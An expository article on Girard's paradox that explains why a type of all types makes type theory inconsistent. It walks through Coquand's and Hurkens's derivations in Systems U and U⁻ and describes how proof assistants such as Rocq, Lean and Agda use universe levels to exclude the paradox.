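# Girard's paradox: why a type of all types makes type theory inconsistent

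## What is a type of all types, and which systems allow one?

Girard's paradox is a result about type theories, which are formal systems used in mathematical logic. The French logician Jean-Yves Girard proved it in his 1972 doctoral thesis. It shows that a type theory of a certain strength proves every proposition, true or false, so it is useless as a logic. In particular, the paradox rules out a type of all types that is a member of itself. Logicians write this rule as Type:Type, and the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf had built a theory on it in 1971. Many current proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, are based on later relatives of Martin-Löf's theory, so their designers have to keep the paradox out.

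### Terms, types and proofs

In a type theory, every object, or term, has a type, and M : A means that the term M has type A. For example, 3 : ℕ means that the number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers. A function type A → B contains the functions that take a term of type A to a term of type B. The function that adds one, λx:ℕ. x + 1, has type ℕ → ℕ; the λ marks the argument. In a dependent function type, the type of the result can vary with the argument. For example, the function that takes a number n and returns a list of n zeros has type Πn:ℕ. List n, where List n is the type of lists of n numbers. Applied to 2, it returns a term of type List 2. The type A → B is the special case in which the type of the result does not depend on the argument.

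The same notation serves for logic. Under propositions as types, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. Martin-Löf, in *An intuitionistic theory of types*, defines a proposition by what one must do to prove it. For example, a proof that 971 is not prime consists of two numbers greater than one and a computation showing that their product is 971. Since 971 is prime, the corresponding type has no terms. A proof of the implication A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of a "for all" statement is a dependent function. Mull (2022), in *Girard’s Paradox*, gives the example of the theorem that every natural number has a prime factorisation. Its proof is a function that takes each number n to a proof that n has one. The type of the resulting proof must mention n because a factorisation of 2 should not count as a factorisation of 100.

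We write ∗ for the type of all propositions. The proposition False, or ⊥, is ∀p:∗. p, meaning "every proposition holds", and the negation of A is A → ⊥. A closed proof h of False, meaning one that rests on no assumptions, is a function that takes any proposition p and returns a proof of it. Applying h to "0 = 1" gives a proof that 0 = 1, which a proof checker will accept. Logicians call a theory with such a proof inconsistent. Every theorem in it is worthless, because the theorem's negation can also be proved.

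Types of types come up when we write a function that works for every type. The identity function on numbers is λx:ℕ. x. To cover all types, the function takes the type as an extra argument and becomes λA:Type. λx:A. x, which has type ΠA:Type. A → A. The argument A has type Type. But Type looks like a type as well, so it too needs a type, and the simplest choice is Type itself. Reinhold (1989) wrote that dependent types and a type of all types together yield "enormous expressive power at very little apparent cost".

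### Pure type systems

Type:Type has many consequences, and a contradiction in a theory with this rule does not show which of them causes it. To find out, one needs a format in which type theories differ only in a few explicit settings. Stefano Berardi and Henk Barendregt developed such a format, the pure type system, in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its settings are the sorts (types whose members are types), the axioms that place one sort inside another, and the rules for forming function types. A rule (s₁, s₂) means that if A : s₁, and if B : s₂ whenever x : A, then Πx:A. B : s₂. The remaining rules are the same in every pure type system. They allow one to use a declared variable, apply a function to an argument of the right type, form a function with λ, and replace a type with another that computes to the same result.

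Higher-order logic, System U⁻ and System U have the same three sorts. The sort ∗ contains the propositions, □ contains the domains, which are the types of the things that propositions are about, and △ contains only □. The axioms are ∗ : □ and □ : △, and the first makes ∗ itself a domain. *A variation of Reynolds-Hurkens Paradox* (Coquand 2023) gives the rules for higher-order logic and System U⁻. Coquand's *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory* adds the rules for System U, with the sorts named prop, type and type₁.

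| Rule | What it permits | Example | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| (∗,∗) | Implications between propositions | φ → ψ : ∗ | Higher-order logic, U⁻, U |
| (□,□) | Functions between domains, including predicates | X → ∗ : □ | Higher-order logic, U⁻, U |
| (□,∗) | Propositions about all members of one domain | ∀p:∗. p : ∗ | Higher-order logic, U⁻, U |
| (△,□) | Domains defined by quantifying over all domains | Πk:□. k → (k → k) → k : □ | U⁻, U |
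| (△,∗) | Propositions about all domains at once | ∀k:□. ∀x:k. x = x : ∗ | U |

All three systems contain False, the proposition ∀p:∗. p. The rule (□,∗) allows this proposition because ∗ : □ and a variable p : ∗ is itself a proposition. For a domain X, the rule (□,□) gives the power type ℘X, which is the type X → ∗ of all predicates on X.

System U⁻ adds polymorphic domains. The example in the table is a domain of natural numbers. Each of its members takes any domain k, a starting point in k and a function from k to k, and applies the function a fixed number of times. System U also allows a single proposition about all domains, for instance that everything in every domain equals itself. In U⁻ one can prove this for an unspecified domain k, but no proposition covers all k together. U⁻ lacks a rule that U has, but it still has all three sorts, because its own rule (△,□) requires △.

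The system λ∗ has one sort, Type, with the axiom Type:Type and the single rule (Type,Type).

The rule (△,□) adds a second layer of impredicativity. A definition is impredicative if it quantifies over a collection that contains the thing defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* (2006) repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a typical Englishman, defined as one who has all the properties that most Englishmen have, although being typical is itself a property. False (⊥), defined as ∀p:∗. p, is impredicative in the same way, because it is itself a proposition and so p may be False. This allows two different proofs of ⊥ → ⊥. One applies a proof x of False to False itself, giving λx:⊥. x ⊥. The other, λx:⊥. λp:∗. x p, does not use the circularity.

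Russell and Henri Poincaré distrusted impredicative definitions, but one level of them is harmless as far as anyone knows. Girard's System F, a calculus built around types such as ΠA. A → A, lets one apply the identity function to its own type. Girard proved that all its computations terminate, which makes it consistent. Higher-order logic has one impredicative sort, ∗. In U⁻ the sort □ is impredicative too, since the definition of the domain of natural numbers above quantifies over domains that include it. Geuvers and Verkoelen, in *Y is not typable in λU*, describe U as higher-order logic with polymorphic domains and quantification over all domains. In slides for a talk on that paper, Geuvers (2025) describes U as two impredicative sorts on top of each other. Coquand roughly summarizes the work on paradoxes as showing that no consistent system can have two such levels.

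Strengthening a consistent type theory even slightly can make it inconsistent. Coquand designed the Calculus of Constructions, a consistent theory, in the mid-1980s. In *Investigating the Tarpeian rock*, Altenkirch (2022) quotes Girard's advice to anyone hoping to strengthen it: "the Tarpeian Rock is close to the Capitol". The rock was the cliff from which the Romans threw traitors.

### Why a contradiction in System U is one in λ∗

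Replacing every ∗, □ and △ by Type turns any closed proof of False in U into one in λ∗. The axioms ∗ : □ and □ : △ become Type:Type, and all five rules in the table become (Type,Type). The steps for variables, application, λ and computation don't depend on a particular sort, so they remain correct. The last line of the new derivation gives a term of type Πp:Type. p, a function that produces a member of any type.

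The translation from U to λ∗ does not work in reverse. In λ∗, for example, a type can depend on a proof, but no rule of U allows a domain to do so. Geuvers and Verkoelen also point out that every domain and every proposition in U has a normal form, which cannot be computed any further, so a program can always decide whether a term has a given type. This property fails in λ∗. Proving U inconsistent is therefore a stronger result than proving Type:Type inconsistent. Altenkirch notes that the contradiction requires neither Type:Type nor any way of building types except function types.

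### From 1971 to 1994

Martin-Löf had good reasons for adopting Type:Type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ideas behind it. First, Russell had defined a type as the range over which a propositional function makes sense. Second, ordinary higher-order reasoning quantifies over all propositions, so the propositions should form such a range, and hence a type. Third, if propositions are the same things as types, the type of propositions is the type of all types. The rule was also useful. According to the handbook chapter *Martin-Löf’s Type Theory*, one could easily interpret first-order arithmetic, second-order logic and simple type theory in the 1971 system.

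Alonzo Church had obtained higher-order logic by adding a type of propositions, with quantifiers, to the simple theory of types. Girard made the same addition to System F to obtain System U. Higher-order logic and System F are each consistent, but Girard's 1972 thesis showed that System U is not, using a version of the Burali-Forti paradox about the ordering of all well-orderings. Martin-Löf's theory is also inconsistent, since it contains λ∗. Martin-Löf thanks Girard for showing him the paradox. To avoid it, he replaced the type of all types with a universe of small types, a change he calls "so drastic" that the new theory no longer contained simple type theory.

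This conflicted with a proof Martin-Löf had given in 1971 that every term of the theory has a normal form. If that were so, the theory would be consistent, because a closed proof of Πp:Type. p in normal form would have to start with λp:Type and continue with a term of type p. The only variable available at that point is p, and its type is Type, so no such term exists.

Coquand's *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory* finds no formal error in the proof. The problem was that the meta-language, the system in which Martin-Löf conducted the argument, also had a type of all types. In outline, such a proof attaches to each type a predicate on its terms and shows that every term satisfies the predicate of its type. For Type itself, the argument must treat the predicates on a type X as forming the type X → Type, where Type again includes all types. Any statement can be proved in an inconsistent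 meta-language, so a proof of normalisation in one is no evidence of normalisation. A consistency proof always depends on the consistency of the system its author reasons in, but a contradiction doesn't require that assumption because it is a definite term that anyone can check.

Girard's thesis left open whether System U⁻ is consistent. Coquand quotes Girard's description of U⁻ as "maybe consistent", and Geuvers and Verkoelen credit Girard with proving System U inconsistent and Coquand with proving the same of U⁻. These specialist papers contradict the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports that Girard first found the paradox in U⁻. Coquand's proof goes back to a congress in Uppsala in August 1991 and appeared in print in 1994. It turns a theorem of the computer scientist John Reynolds, that System F has no model in which types are ordinary sets, into a proof of False.

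Coquand realized that this answered Girard's question only after he wrote the argument out as a pure type system, where one can check which rules a proof uses, and saw that it never used (△,∗). In 1986 he had published another paradox, closer to Girard's original and stated in System U. Hugo Herbelin and Alexandre Miquel later found that it also works in U⁻ after a slight change. Polymorphic domains are therefore enough to produce a contradiction, even without the ability to state propositions about all domains, which looks like the most dangerous feature of U.

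### Why Russell's argument does not carry over at once

Readers who know Russell's paradox may wonder why this took so much work. Naive set theory allows a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves, and R is then a member of itself exactly if it is not. Given a type of all types, the obvious next step seems to be to form the type of all types that are not elements of themselves.

The step fails because x ∈ x is a formula, while x : x is a judgment. In set theory, one can negate the formula x ∈ x and use it to define a set. In type theory, a judgment M : A is a claim about the theory that one establishes by following the typing rules. It is not a term and has no type, so one cannot put it in front of an arrow to form "x : x implies False". One can derive Type:Type in λ∗, but one cannot state, as a proposition of λ∗, that a type is or is not a member of itself.

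Using predicates in place of membership, one could define R x as ¬(x x), "the predicate x does not hold of x", but this definition is not legal in higher-order logic. It requires x to be both a predicate on some domain X and a member of X, so X and X → ∗ would have to be the same domain, and higher-order logic has no such domain. If the definition were legal, R R would unfold to ¬(R R), then to ¬¬(R R), and so on without end. U has no proposition that unfolds forever into its own negation either, because every proposition in U has a normal form. A contradiction in U must instead use a relation that can be defined and negated inside the system. Girard used the relation that holds between two orderings when the first fits below some element of the second.

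## How is the contradiction derived?

Girard's proof adapts the Burali-Forti paradox, which concerns the ordinal numbers of set theory. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-orderings, which are linear orderings, like that of the natural numbers, in which every non-empty set of elements has a first element. One ordinal is smaller than another if an ordering of the first length fits below some element of an ordering of the second. The ordinals below any ordinal α form an ordering of length α. For example, the ordinals below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, which form an ordering of length 3.

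The ordinals are themselves well-ordered by size. If they formed a set, it would have some length Ω, and Ω would be an ordinal. But the ordinals below Ω also form an ordering of length Ω, so the ordering of all ordinals would be exactly as long as the part of it that stops before Ω. This would mean Ω < Ω, which is impossible because nothing in a well-ordering comes before itself. The paradox takes its name from Cesare Burali-Forti's 1897 paper, and Russell published it as a contradiction in 1903. Set theorists avoid it by denying that the ordinals form a set.

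### The ordering of all orderings

Type theory needs a definition of well-foundedness that mentions only predicates. Given a relation < on a domain X, a predicate p on X is inductive if, for every element x, p holds of x whenever it holds of everything below x. An element is well-founded if every inductive predicate holds of it, and a relation is well-founded if all its elements are. For the usual order on the natural numbers, well-foundedness is the principle of induction.

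A well-founded element is never below itself. To see this, let p y mean "y is not below y", and suppose p holds of everything below x. If x were below x, then p would hold of x, so x would not be below x, which is a contradiction. Hence p is inductive, so it holds of every well-founded element.

The version of Girard's argument below goes back to Coquand (1986), in *An Analysis of Girard's Paradox*. Debian's *universes-buraliforti-redef.v*, a test file for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), contains every step. The argument starts from a domain A₀ that has a code for every relation on every domain. Altenkirch gives one for System U:

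A₀ = (ΠX:□. (X → X → ∗) → ∗) → ∗

The code of a relation R on X is λf. f X R, which takes a property f that relations on any domain can have and returns the proposition that R has it. Relations with equal codes therefore share all their properties. Suppose R on X and S on Y have the same code. The identity function preserves order from R to R, so R has the property "there is an order-preserving function from R to this relation". S must have it too, which gives an order-preserving function from X to Y. Reinhold (1989), in *Typechecking Is Undecidable When 'Type' Is a Type*, points out that a more obvious code, a tuple of the domain and the relation, fails in λ∗ because one cannot extract the later components.

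Next, we order the codes. Code a lies below code b if a codes a relation R on X, b codes a well-founded relation S on Y, and R fits below some element m of Y. R fits below m if some order-preserving function from X to Y sends every element of X to something below m. We then derive the contradiction in five steps.

1. The order on codes is transitive. If R fits below m in S, and S fits below n in T, then composing the two functions fits R below n in T.
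2. The order on codes is well-founded. A code below b fits below some m in a well-founded relation S, and anything below that code fits below an element of S that is itself below m. Induction on m therefore shows that the code is well-founded.
3. The order on codes is a relation on the domain A₀, so it has a code. Call it Ω.
4. For each code a, let F(a) be the code of the same order restricted to the codes below a. F(a) lies below Ω, since the codes below a fit below a in A₀. If a lies below b, then F(a) lies below F(b), because the codes below a are also below b, and a itself serves as the bound.
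5. F is thus an order-preserving function from A₀ to A₀ that sends everything below Ω. The order that Ω codes fits below one of its own elements, Ω, so Ω lies below Ω. By step 2 this cannot happen.

Step 3 corresponds to the assumption that the ordinals form a set. It works because A₀, defined by quantifying over all domains, is one of those domains. The definition of the order on codes also quantifies over all domains, since it begins "there are domains X and Y". This requires the rule (△,∗), so this version belongs to System U and not to U⁻.

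The argument can be stated briefly in words, but the formal term that expresses it is long. Reinhold found the term too complex to write out by hand and built it for λ∗ with a type-checking program written for the purpose.

### Hurkens's proof

In 1995 Antonius Hurkens published a much shorter derivation, which needs only System U⁻. Altenkirch calls it "nice and short but hard to explain". The idea is easier to understand when first stated in terms of sets, as in *Library hilbert.Paradoxical*, a Rocq development from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux.

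Suppose a domain U has a function σ that gives, for each element x, the set of elements below x, and a function τ that turns any set of elements into a single element. Let δx be τ(σ x), the element obtained by turning the set below x back into an element. Hurkens requires the elements below τ(X) to be the δx for x in X, rather than the members of X themselves. It follows that if y is below x, then δy is below δx.

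Let Ω be the result of applying τ to the set of all well-founded elements, so that the elements below Ω are the δw for well-founded w. Ω is well-founded, so δΩ lies below Ω. This is a contradiction, because no well-founded element y has δy below it. The proof of this claim is by induction. Suppose it holds for everything below x, but δx is below x. Since δ preserves the order, δ(δx) is below δx, so the claim fails for δx, which contradicts the assumption.

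A proof in U⁻ needs an actual domain with such functions, and the equation between them has to hold by computation alone. Sets make this awkward. To show that applying two functions in turn to the members of a set is the same as applying their composite, LaBRI invokes an axiom that sets with the same members are equal. With ℘℘ in place of ℘, the corresponding law holds by computation. Hurkens therefore lets σ x be a collection of predicates, and one can read σ x p as "p holds of everything below x". The definitions are:

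U = ΠX:□. (℘℘X → X) → ℘℘X

τ t = λX. λf. λp. t (λx. p (f (x X f)))

σ s = s U τ

A member of U takes any domain X and any function f from ℘℘X to X, and returns a member of ℘℘X. The function τ goes from ℘℘U to U, and σ goes from U to ℘℘U. The definition of σ applies a member s of U to U itself, which is allowed because the rule (△,□) makes U a domain.

Unfolding the definitions gives the equation on which the whole proof rests:

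σ (τ t) p = τ t U τ p = t (λx. p (τ (x U τ))) = t (λx. p (τ (σ x)))

The last expression is t applied to p ∘ δ, the predicate that holds of x when p holds of δx. If t is σ x, the equation becomes σ (δx) p = σ x (p ∘ δ). In words, p holds of everything below δx exactly when p ∘ δ holds of everything below x.

A predicate p is inductive, written Ind p, if ∀x. σ x p → p x. This is the earlier definition with σ x p replacing "p holds of everything below x". Let Ω = τ Ind. By the equation, σ Ω p is the statement that p ∘ δ is inductive.

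Every inductive predicate p holds of Ω. Since p is inductive, it is enough to prove σ Ω p, which means that p ∘ δ is inductive. Suppose σ x (p ∘ δ) for some x. By the equation, this is σ (δx) p, so p holds of δx because p is inductive. Hence p ∘ δ is inductive, and Ω is well-founded.

To refute this, Hurkens uses the predicate

Δ y = ¬∀p. (σ y p → p (δy))

Altenkirch makes the order explicit by defining "z is below y" as ∀p. (σ y p → p z). With this definition, Δ y means that δy is not below y.

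Δ is inductive. Suppose σ x Δ, and suppose for contradiction that δx is below x, so that every p with σ x p holds of δx. Taking Δ for p gives Δ (δx), which means that δ(δx) is not below δx. But δ(δx) is below δx, because if σ (δx) p, then σ x (p ∘ δ) by the equation, so p ∘ δ holds of δx, which means that p holds of δ(δx).

The first part of the argument proved that every inductive predicate holds of Ω, but this claim can also be refuted, because it leads to a contradiction. If it is true, then Δ, which is inductive, holds of Ω, so δΩ is not below Ω. But the claim also implies that δΩ is below Ω, because if σ Ω p, then p ∘ δ is inductive, so p ∘ δ holds of Ω and p holds of δΩ.

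Each part of the argument is a short term:

| Name | What it proves | Term |
|---|---|---|
| W | ∀p. Ind p → p Ω | λp. λi. i Ω (λx. i (δx)) |
| D | Ind Δ | λx. λk. λl. l Δ k (λp. l (p ∘ δ)) |
| N | ¬∀p. (Ind p → p Ω) | λh. h Δ D (λp. h (p ∘ δ)) |
| N W | ⊥ | N applied to W |

In W, for example, i is the assumption that p is inductive. Applying i to Ω reduces the goal to σ Ω p, which λx. i (δx) proves. The quantifiers in the table range over U or over predicates on U, each a single domain, so the proof does not use (△,∗).

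### Proofs in Agda, Rocq and Lean

Coquand (2020), in *Some remarks about impredicativity*, lists the same three terms and reports that the proof assistant Agda accepts the proof when Type:Type is enabled. On Coquand's slide, the definition of U ends in X instead of Hurkens's ℘℘X, but the slide's τ and σ have the right types only if it ends in ℘℘X. Altenkirch's Agda proof follows the same steps.

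Rocq's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens* proves the result for a slightly rearranged U. Its three lemmas correspond to W, D and N, but an arbitrary proposition F replaces ⊥, so the final theorem proves F. Rocq does not contain U⁻, so the library takes two universes and their operations for forming functions as hypotheses. *Notes on axiomatising Hurkens's Paradox* (Spiwack 2018) explains which computation rules these hypotheses must include. The derivation requires computing with functions on domains, as in the equation for σ and τ, but not simplifying proofs.

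The same approach works in Lean, another proof assistant, where one cannot state Type:Type directly. The file *logic.girard* in mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, assumes an operation that takes any family of types indexed by a whole universe and returns a function type inside that universe. It also assumes matching forms of λ and application that obey the usual computation rule. Together, these assumptions lead to a contradiction.

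When the paradox is proved from explicit hypotheses, it can also be used to prove ordinary theorems. Spiwack describes a proof that if every proposition is true or false, then any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Suppose some proposition Q had two different proofs, a and b. Assign a to every true proposition and b to every false one. Since a and b differ, the proof assigned to a proposition shows whether it is true, so Q contains a copy of the type of all propositions. Hurkens's argument then gives a contradiction.

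### Why the equation leads to a contradiction

Hurkens's proof uses only one fact about U, the equation σ (τ t) p = t (p ∘ δ). Coquand's 2023 variation shows why such an equation can lead to a contradiction, starting from Cantor's theorem that a set cannot contain a copy of its own power set.

Suppose first that some domain A has functions τ from ℘℘A to A and σ from A to ℘℘A, and that σ (τ t) computes to t. Then ℘℘A is a judgmental retract of A: τ stores any collection of predicates on A as an element of A, and σ reads it back unchanged. Coquand shows that this alone makes higher-order logic inconsistent.

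Say that x lists p if σ x p holds. Let p₀ be the predicate that holds of x if x lists no predicate that holds of x. Let x₀ be the element that lists exactly those predicates p for which nothing satisfying p lists p. In symbols:

p₀ x = ∀p. (p x → ¬σ x p)

x₀ = τ (λp. ∀x. (p x → ¬σ x p))

Anything that satisfies p₀ lists no predicate that holds of it, so it does not list p₀. By the definition of x₀, it follows that x₀ lists p₀. The element x₀ also satisfies p₀. To see this, suppose x₀ listed some p that held of x₀. By the definition of x₀, nothing satisfying p lists p, so x₀ would not list p, which is a contradiction. Hence x₀ both satisfies p₀ and lists it, which contradicts the definition of p₀. The argument closely resembles Russell's paradox.

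U⁻ has no domain as convenient as this, but it does have A = ΠX:□. (℘℘X → X) → X, with functions for which reading back t gives t with each p replaced by p ∘ δ. This is the same equation as Hurkens's. Coquand repairs the argument by redefining p₀ x as ∀p. (p (δx) → ¬σ x p). This works because δ preserves both conditions: if p₀ holds of x, it holds of δx, and if nothing satisfying p lists p, then nothing satisfying p ∘ δ lists p ∘ δ. While preparing the 2020 talk, Coquand also found that Hurkens's own proof works for this A.

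The domain A comes from Reynolds's theorem about System F. According to Coquand, Reynolds conjectured in 1983 that System F has a set-theoretic model and proved the opposite a year later. In such a model, with two truth values in place of ∗, one could use A to construct a set in one-to-one correspondence with the collection of all sets of its subsets. Cantor's theorem rules this out because that collection is always larger than the set itself.

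Coquand's 1994 paradox carries out Reynolds's reasoning inside U⁻. A does not match ℘℘A exactly, because σ and τ are not inverses of each other. Coquand corrected this with a partial equivalence relation, which treats some elements as equal and ignores any element not related to itself. The method works but is long. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (Alonso, 2026) describes a Rocq proof in this style that takes nearly six hundred lines to show that no single proposition can contain a copy of all propositions. Hurkens's proof and the 2023 variation avoid the extra relation by working directly with the weaker equation.

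Hurkens's proof can therefore be read as a variant of either Burali-Forti's paradox or Russell's. Altenkirch calls it a variant of Burali-Forti, and Coquand agrees that this was Hurkens's intuition. Ω plays the role of the ordinal of all ordinals, although the proof never codes an ordering and never needs the order to be transitive. The Burali-Forti reading is the better guide to the individual steps, since it explains why one would think of Ω and Δ. The Russell reading seems to us a better account of what goes wrong, because it traces the contradiction to the attempt to fit ℘℘A inside A.

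Russell's argument works almost unchanged in a theory that has Type:Type and also lets one define trees, where a tree consists of a type of branches, which can be any type, and a subtree for each branch. Since the type of trees is a type, there is a tree whose immediate subtrees are exactly the trees that are not immediate subtrees of themselves. This tree is an immediate subtree of itself if and only if it is not. Coquand published the argument in 1992, and Altenkirch considers it the easiest of the paradoxes to understand. However, it relies on both Type:Type and a type of trees, and Coquand was unable to adapt it to U⁻.

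## How do type theories and proof assistants keep the paradox out?

Martin-Löf's first repair, in 1972, replaced the type of all types with a type of only some types. Such a type, whose members are themselves types, is called a universe. This one contained ℕ and every type built from its members by forming function types, pair types and so on, but not itself. Martin-Löf called its members small types. The theory still has an identity function for all small types, but the type of that function quantifies over the universe and so is not small.

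With a single universe, one cannot write a function that also covers larger types, such as the universe itself. A later version, published in 1975, therefore has an infinite sequence of universes, Type₀ : Type₁ : Type₂ and so on, each a member of the next. The proof assistants Rocq, Lean and Agda all use this kind of hierarchy.

### Levels

The number of a universe is its level. The level of a function type is the higher of the levels of its two parts. If A : Typeᵢ and B : Typeⱼ for every x : A, then Πx:A. B belongs to Typeₖ, where k = max(i, j). For example, ℕ → ℕ belongs to Type₀, while ΠA:Type₀. A → A belongs to Type₁ because Type₀ is a member of Type₁. A function of this second type accepts ℕ as its first argument but not its own type, which is one level too high.

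The rule for function types blocks Hurkens's proof, which needs the rule (△,□) of System U⁻ to make its type U a domain. Let X range over Typeᵢ, where i is high enough that Typeᵢ contains the type of propositions. Then U = ΠX:Typeᵢ. (℘℘X → X) → ℘℘X belongs to Typeᵢ₊₁. But the definition σ s = s U τ applies s, a member of U, to U itself, which requires U to belong to Typeᵢ. Choosing a larger i does not help, because the level of U rises with i.

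The level rule is safe but inconvenient, and two features make it easier to use. The first, cumulativity, makes every member of Typeᵢ also a member of Typeᵢ₊₁. Since ℕ : Type₀, cumulativity gives ℕ : Type₁, so a function of type ΠA:Type₁. A → A can be applied to ℕ. Without cumulativity, one first has to make a copy of ℕ that belongs to Type₁.

Universe polymorphism lets a user state a definition once for all levels. The Rocq manual illustrates it with the identity function. By default, Rocq gives the function one fixed level u, and applying it to itself fails because u would have to be smaller than itself. If the user declares the function polymorphic, Rocq accepts the self-application. It uses two copies of the function, at levels u and u₀, and records that u₀ must be smaller than u.

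The manual's larger example uses monoids, each represented as a type with a binary operation and a unit. The monoids at level i form a monoid whose operation is the product of two monoids. This monoid of monoids belongs to a level j above i, so it is not one of its own elements.

### A rejected proof, step by step

Rocq users rarely write levels by hand. Rocq gives each occurrence of the word Type its own unknown level, collects the constraints that these levels must satisfy, and rejects a definition if no choice of levels satisfies them all. Rocq accepts the text "Type : Type" because the two occurrences stand for different universes. Rocq's library file on Hurkens's paradox relies on this when it defines Type2 as Type and then defines Type1 as "Type : Type2", which places one universe inside another.

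The Burali-Forti version of Girard's argument needs a domain A₀ with a code for every relation on every domain. Alonso describes what happens when one tries to supply it in Rocq. The obvious choice is a record with two fields, a type and a relation on that type:

Record A₀ : Type := i₀ { X₀ : Type ; R₀ : X₀ → X₀ → Prop }

Prop is Rocq's type of propositions, and i₀ builds a code from a type and a relation. One can extract both components from a Rocq record, but not from the tuples available in λ∗. This makes it possible to prove in Rocq that if two codes are equal, there is an order-preserving function between their relations.

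1. The types that the record stores belong to some universe Typeⱼ.
2. The record has a field that ranges over all of Typeⱼ, so the record itself belongs to a higher universe. If A₀ : Typeᵢ, then j < i.
3. The paradox needs the code Ω, which stores A₀ together with the order on codes. A₀ must therefore be one of the types that the record can store, so i ≤ j.
4. No numbers satisfy j < i ≤ j.

Rocq accepts both the record and the derivation of False from the hypothesis that a suitable A₀ exists. It rejects only the line that combines them, and reports a universe inconsistency. The kernel stops because it finds a cycle in the constraints and, as Alonso points out, does not detect the paradox itself.

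### Three proof assistants and an alternative

The three systems differ in how they handle levels:

| | Rocq | Lean | Agda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulativity | Yes | No; the user lifts types explicitly | Off by default; an option adds it |
| Universe polymorphism | The user switches it on | Definitions take levels as parameters | Levels are ordinary arguments |
| Impredicative Prop | Yes | Yes; any two proofs of a proposition count as equal | No; an optional Prop has levels of its own |

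Rocq's manual still labels universe polymorphism experimental. Chan and Weirich (2023) describe errors about levels as a common problem for users of proof assistants, and propose Stratified Type Theory, which has no hierarchy of universes. It keeps Type:Type and attaches levels to judgments rather than to universes. Each judgment gives a term a type at some level k, and a dependent function at level k can only take arguments from a level strictly below k.

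This blocks Hurkens's proof for much the same reason as before. U would quantify over types at some level j and would be at a higher level, so its members could not take U as an argument. The function type must record the level of its argument, because otherwise one could raise a function from level 1 to level 2, as the theory permits, and then apply it to its own type.

Chan and Weirich proved the core of this theory consistent and checked the proof in Agda. But the core is too strict for comfortable use. It rejects a function that applies a given identity function to itself, although Rocq accepts the corresponding definition. The full theory adds non-dependent functions whose arguments can be at the same level as the function. Whether the full theory is consistent is an open problem. Chan and Weirich believe it is, and report that their type checker rejects some well-known paradoxes.

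### Why one impredicative sort is safe

Rocq and Lean make one exception to the level rule. If B is a proposition, then Πx:A. B is also a proposition, whatever the level of A, which makes Prop impredicative. This exception extends the rule (□,∗) of higher-order logic to every universe.

The usual classical model shows why this is harmless. Each proposition in the model is one of two truth values, true or false, and "for all x in A, P x" is still one of those two values however large A is.

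When types can have many members, □ cannot be impredicative if its members are ordinary sets. Suppose it were, and let E = ΠX:□. ℘X, so that each member of E chooses a subset of every domain X in □. Because □ is impredicative, E would itself be a domain in □, so each member of E would also choose a subset of E. For each subset of E, some member would choose it. E would then have at least as many members as ℘E, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

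System F has no model in ordinary sets either, yet it is consistent, so the lack of such a model is not itself a contradiction. The type A = ΠX:∗. (℘℘X → X) → X, which is Reynolds's type with X ranging over propositions, shows why a second impredicative sort does lead to one. In Rocq, A is itself a proposition, and one can store any collection of predicates on A as a member of A. Reading the collection back would mean applying that member to ℘℘A, which is not a proposition because its members are functions that return propositions. If □ is impredicative too, one can define A with X ranging over □. Then A and ℘℘A are both domains, so reading back works and the contradiction follows.

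### What Hurkens's argument still forbids

The obstacle disappears if some proposition B contains a copy of Prop, because predicates can then take values in B. The type (A → B) → B is a proposition, so reading back works again. Rocq and Lean are consistent only if no such B exists, so they must also exclude anything that would indirectly supply one.

Rocq's library derives several such prohibitions from Hurkens's proof. For example, a universe above Prop cannot be a retract of Prop. Suppose there were functions down, from Type₁ to Prop, and up, from Prop to Type₁, with up (down A) = A for every A in Type₁. One could then quantify over all propositions P, using up P in place of A, instead of over all A in Type₁. Since Prop belongs to Type₁, the resulting type would stay in Type₁. This would make Type₁ impredicative, with the impredicative Prop inside it, as in U⁻. The library also proves that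 no universe equals one of its own members, so Prop and Type₁ are different.

Excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is true or false, raises a subtler problem. Rocq's lowest universe of data is called Set, and it contains types such as ℕ and bool, the type of the values true and false. Set obeys the level rule by default, but an option makes it impredicative. With this option Rocq has two impredicative sorts, Prop and Set. Neither is a member of the other, and nobody has derived a contradiction from the option alone.

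Adding a strong form of excluded middle to this system gives a function that takes any proposition and returns either a proof of it or a proof of its negation, as a result that programs can branch on. With this function, one can define a map from Prop to bool that sends true propositions to true and the others to false. If the map sends a proposition to b, that proposition is logically equivalent to "b = true". So bool contains a copy of Prop, and because bool belongs to the impredicative Set, Hurkens's argument yields False.

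The contradiction requires both ingredients. Lean's axiom of choice provides a function from propositions to true and false, but this is harmless because Lean's type of truth values is in a universe that obeys the level rule. Excluded middle stated inside Prop is weaker, since Rocq does not let a program choose its output according to which side of such a disjunction holds. It can still lead to a contradiction when combined with other axioms. *critical-bugs.md*, a list of serious flaws that Rocq's developers kept when the system was called Coq, includes a case in which axioms in the library of real numbers contradicted impredicative Set.

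### What consistency rests on

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory as strong as Rocq's or Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians instead prove that such a theory is consistent if some other theory is.

Benjamin Werner gave such a result for Rocq's theory in 1997, and Mario Carneiro gave one for Lean's in a 2019 thesis. Both interpret types as sets in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, extended with inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that power sets and unions of smaller sets never reach it. The sets below it are closed under all the ways of forming types, so they can serve as a universe. Each additional universe needs roughly one more inaccessible cardinal. A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it is enough to assume that, for each natural number n, there are n inaccessible cardinals.

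If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that even one inaccessible cardinal exists. But set theorists regard adding such cardinals as a mild extension, and Carneiro's thesis shows that a consistency proof for Lean needs an assumption this strong, because Lean can build models of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These results are much better evidence of consistency than Martin-Löf's 1971 normalisation proof, whose meta-language also had a type of all types. However, they apply only to the theories as written. Werner's proof, for example, predates universe polymorphism in Rocq and so does not cover it.

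### Flaws in the checkers

A proof assistant has a kernel, the part of the program that checks every proof against the rules of the theory. A bug in the kernel can cause it to accept a proof of False even if the theory is consistent. Researchers found such bugs in Rocq and Lean in 2026.

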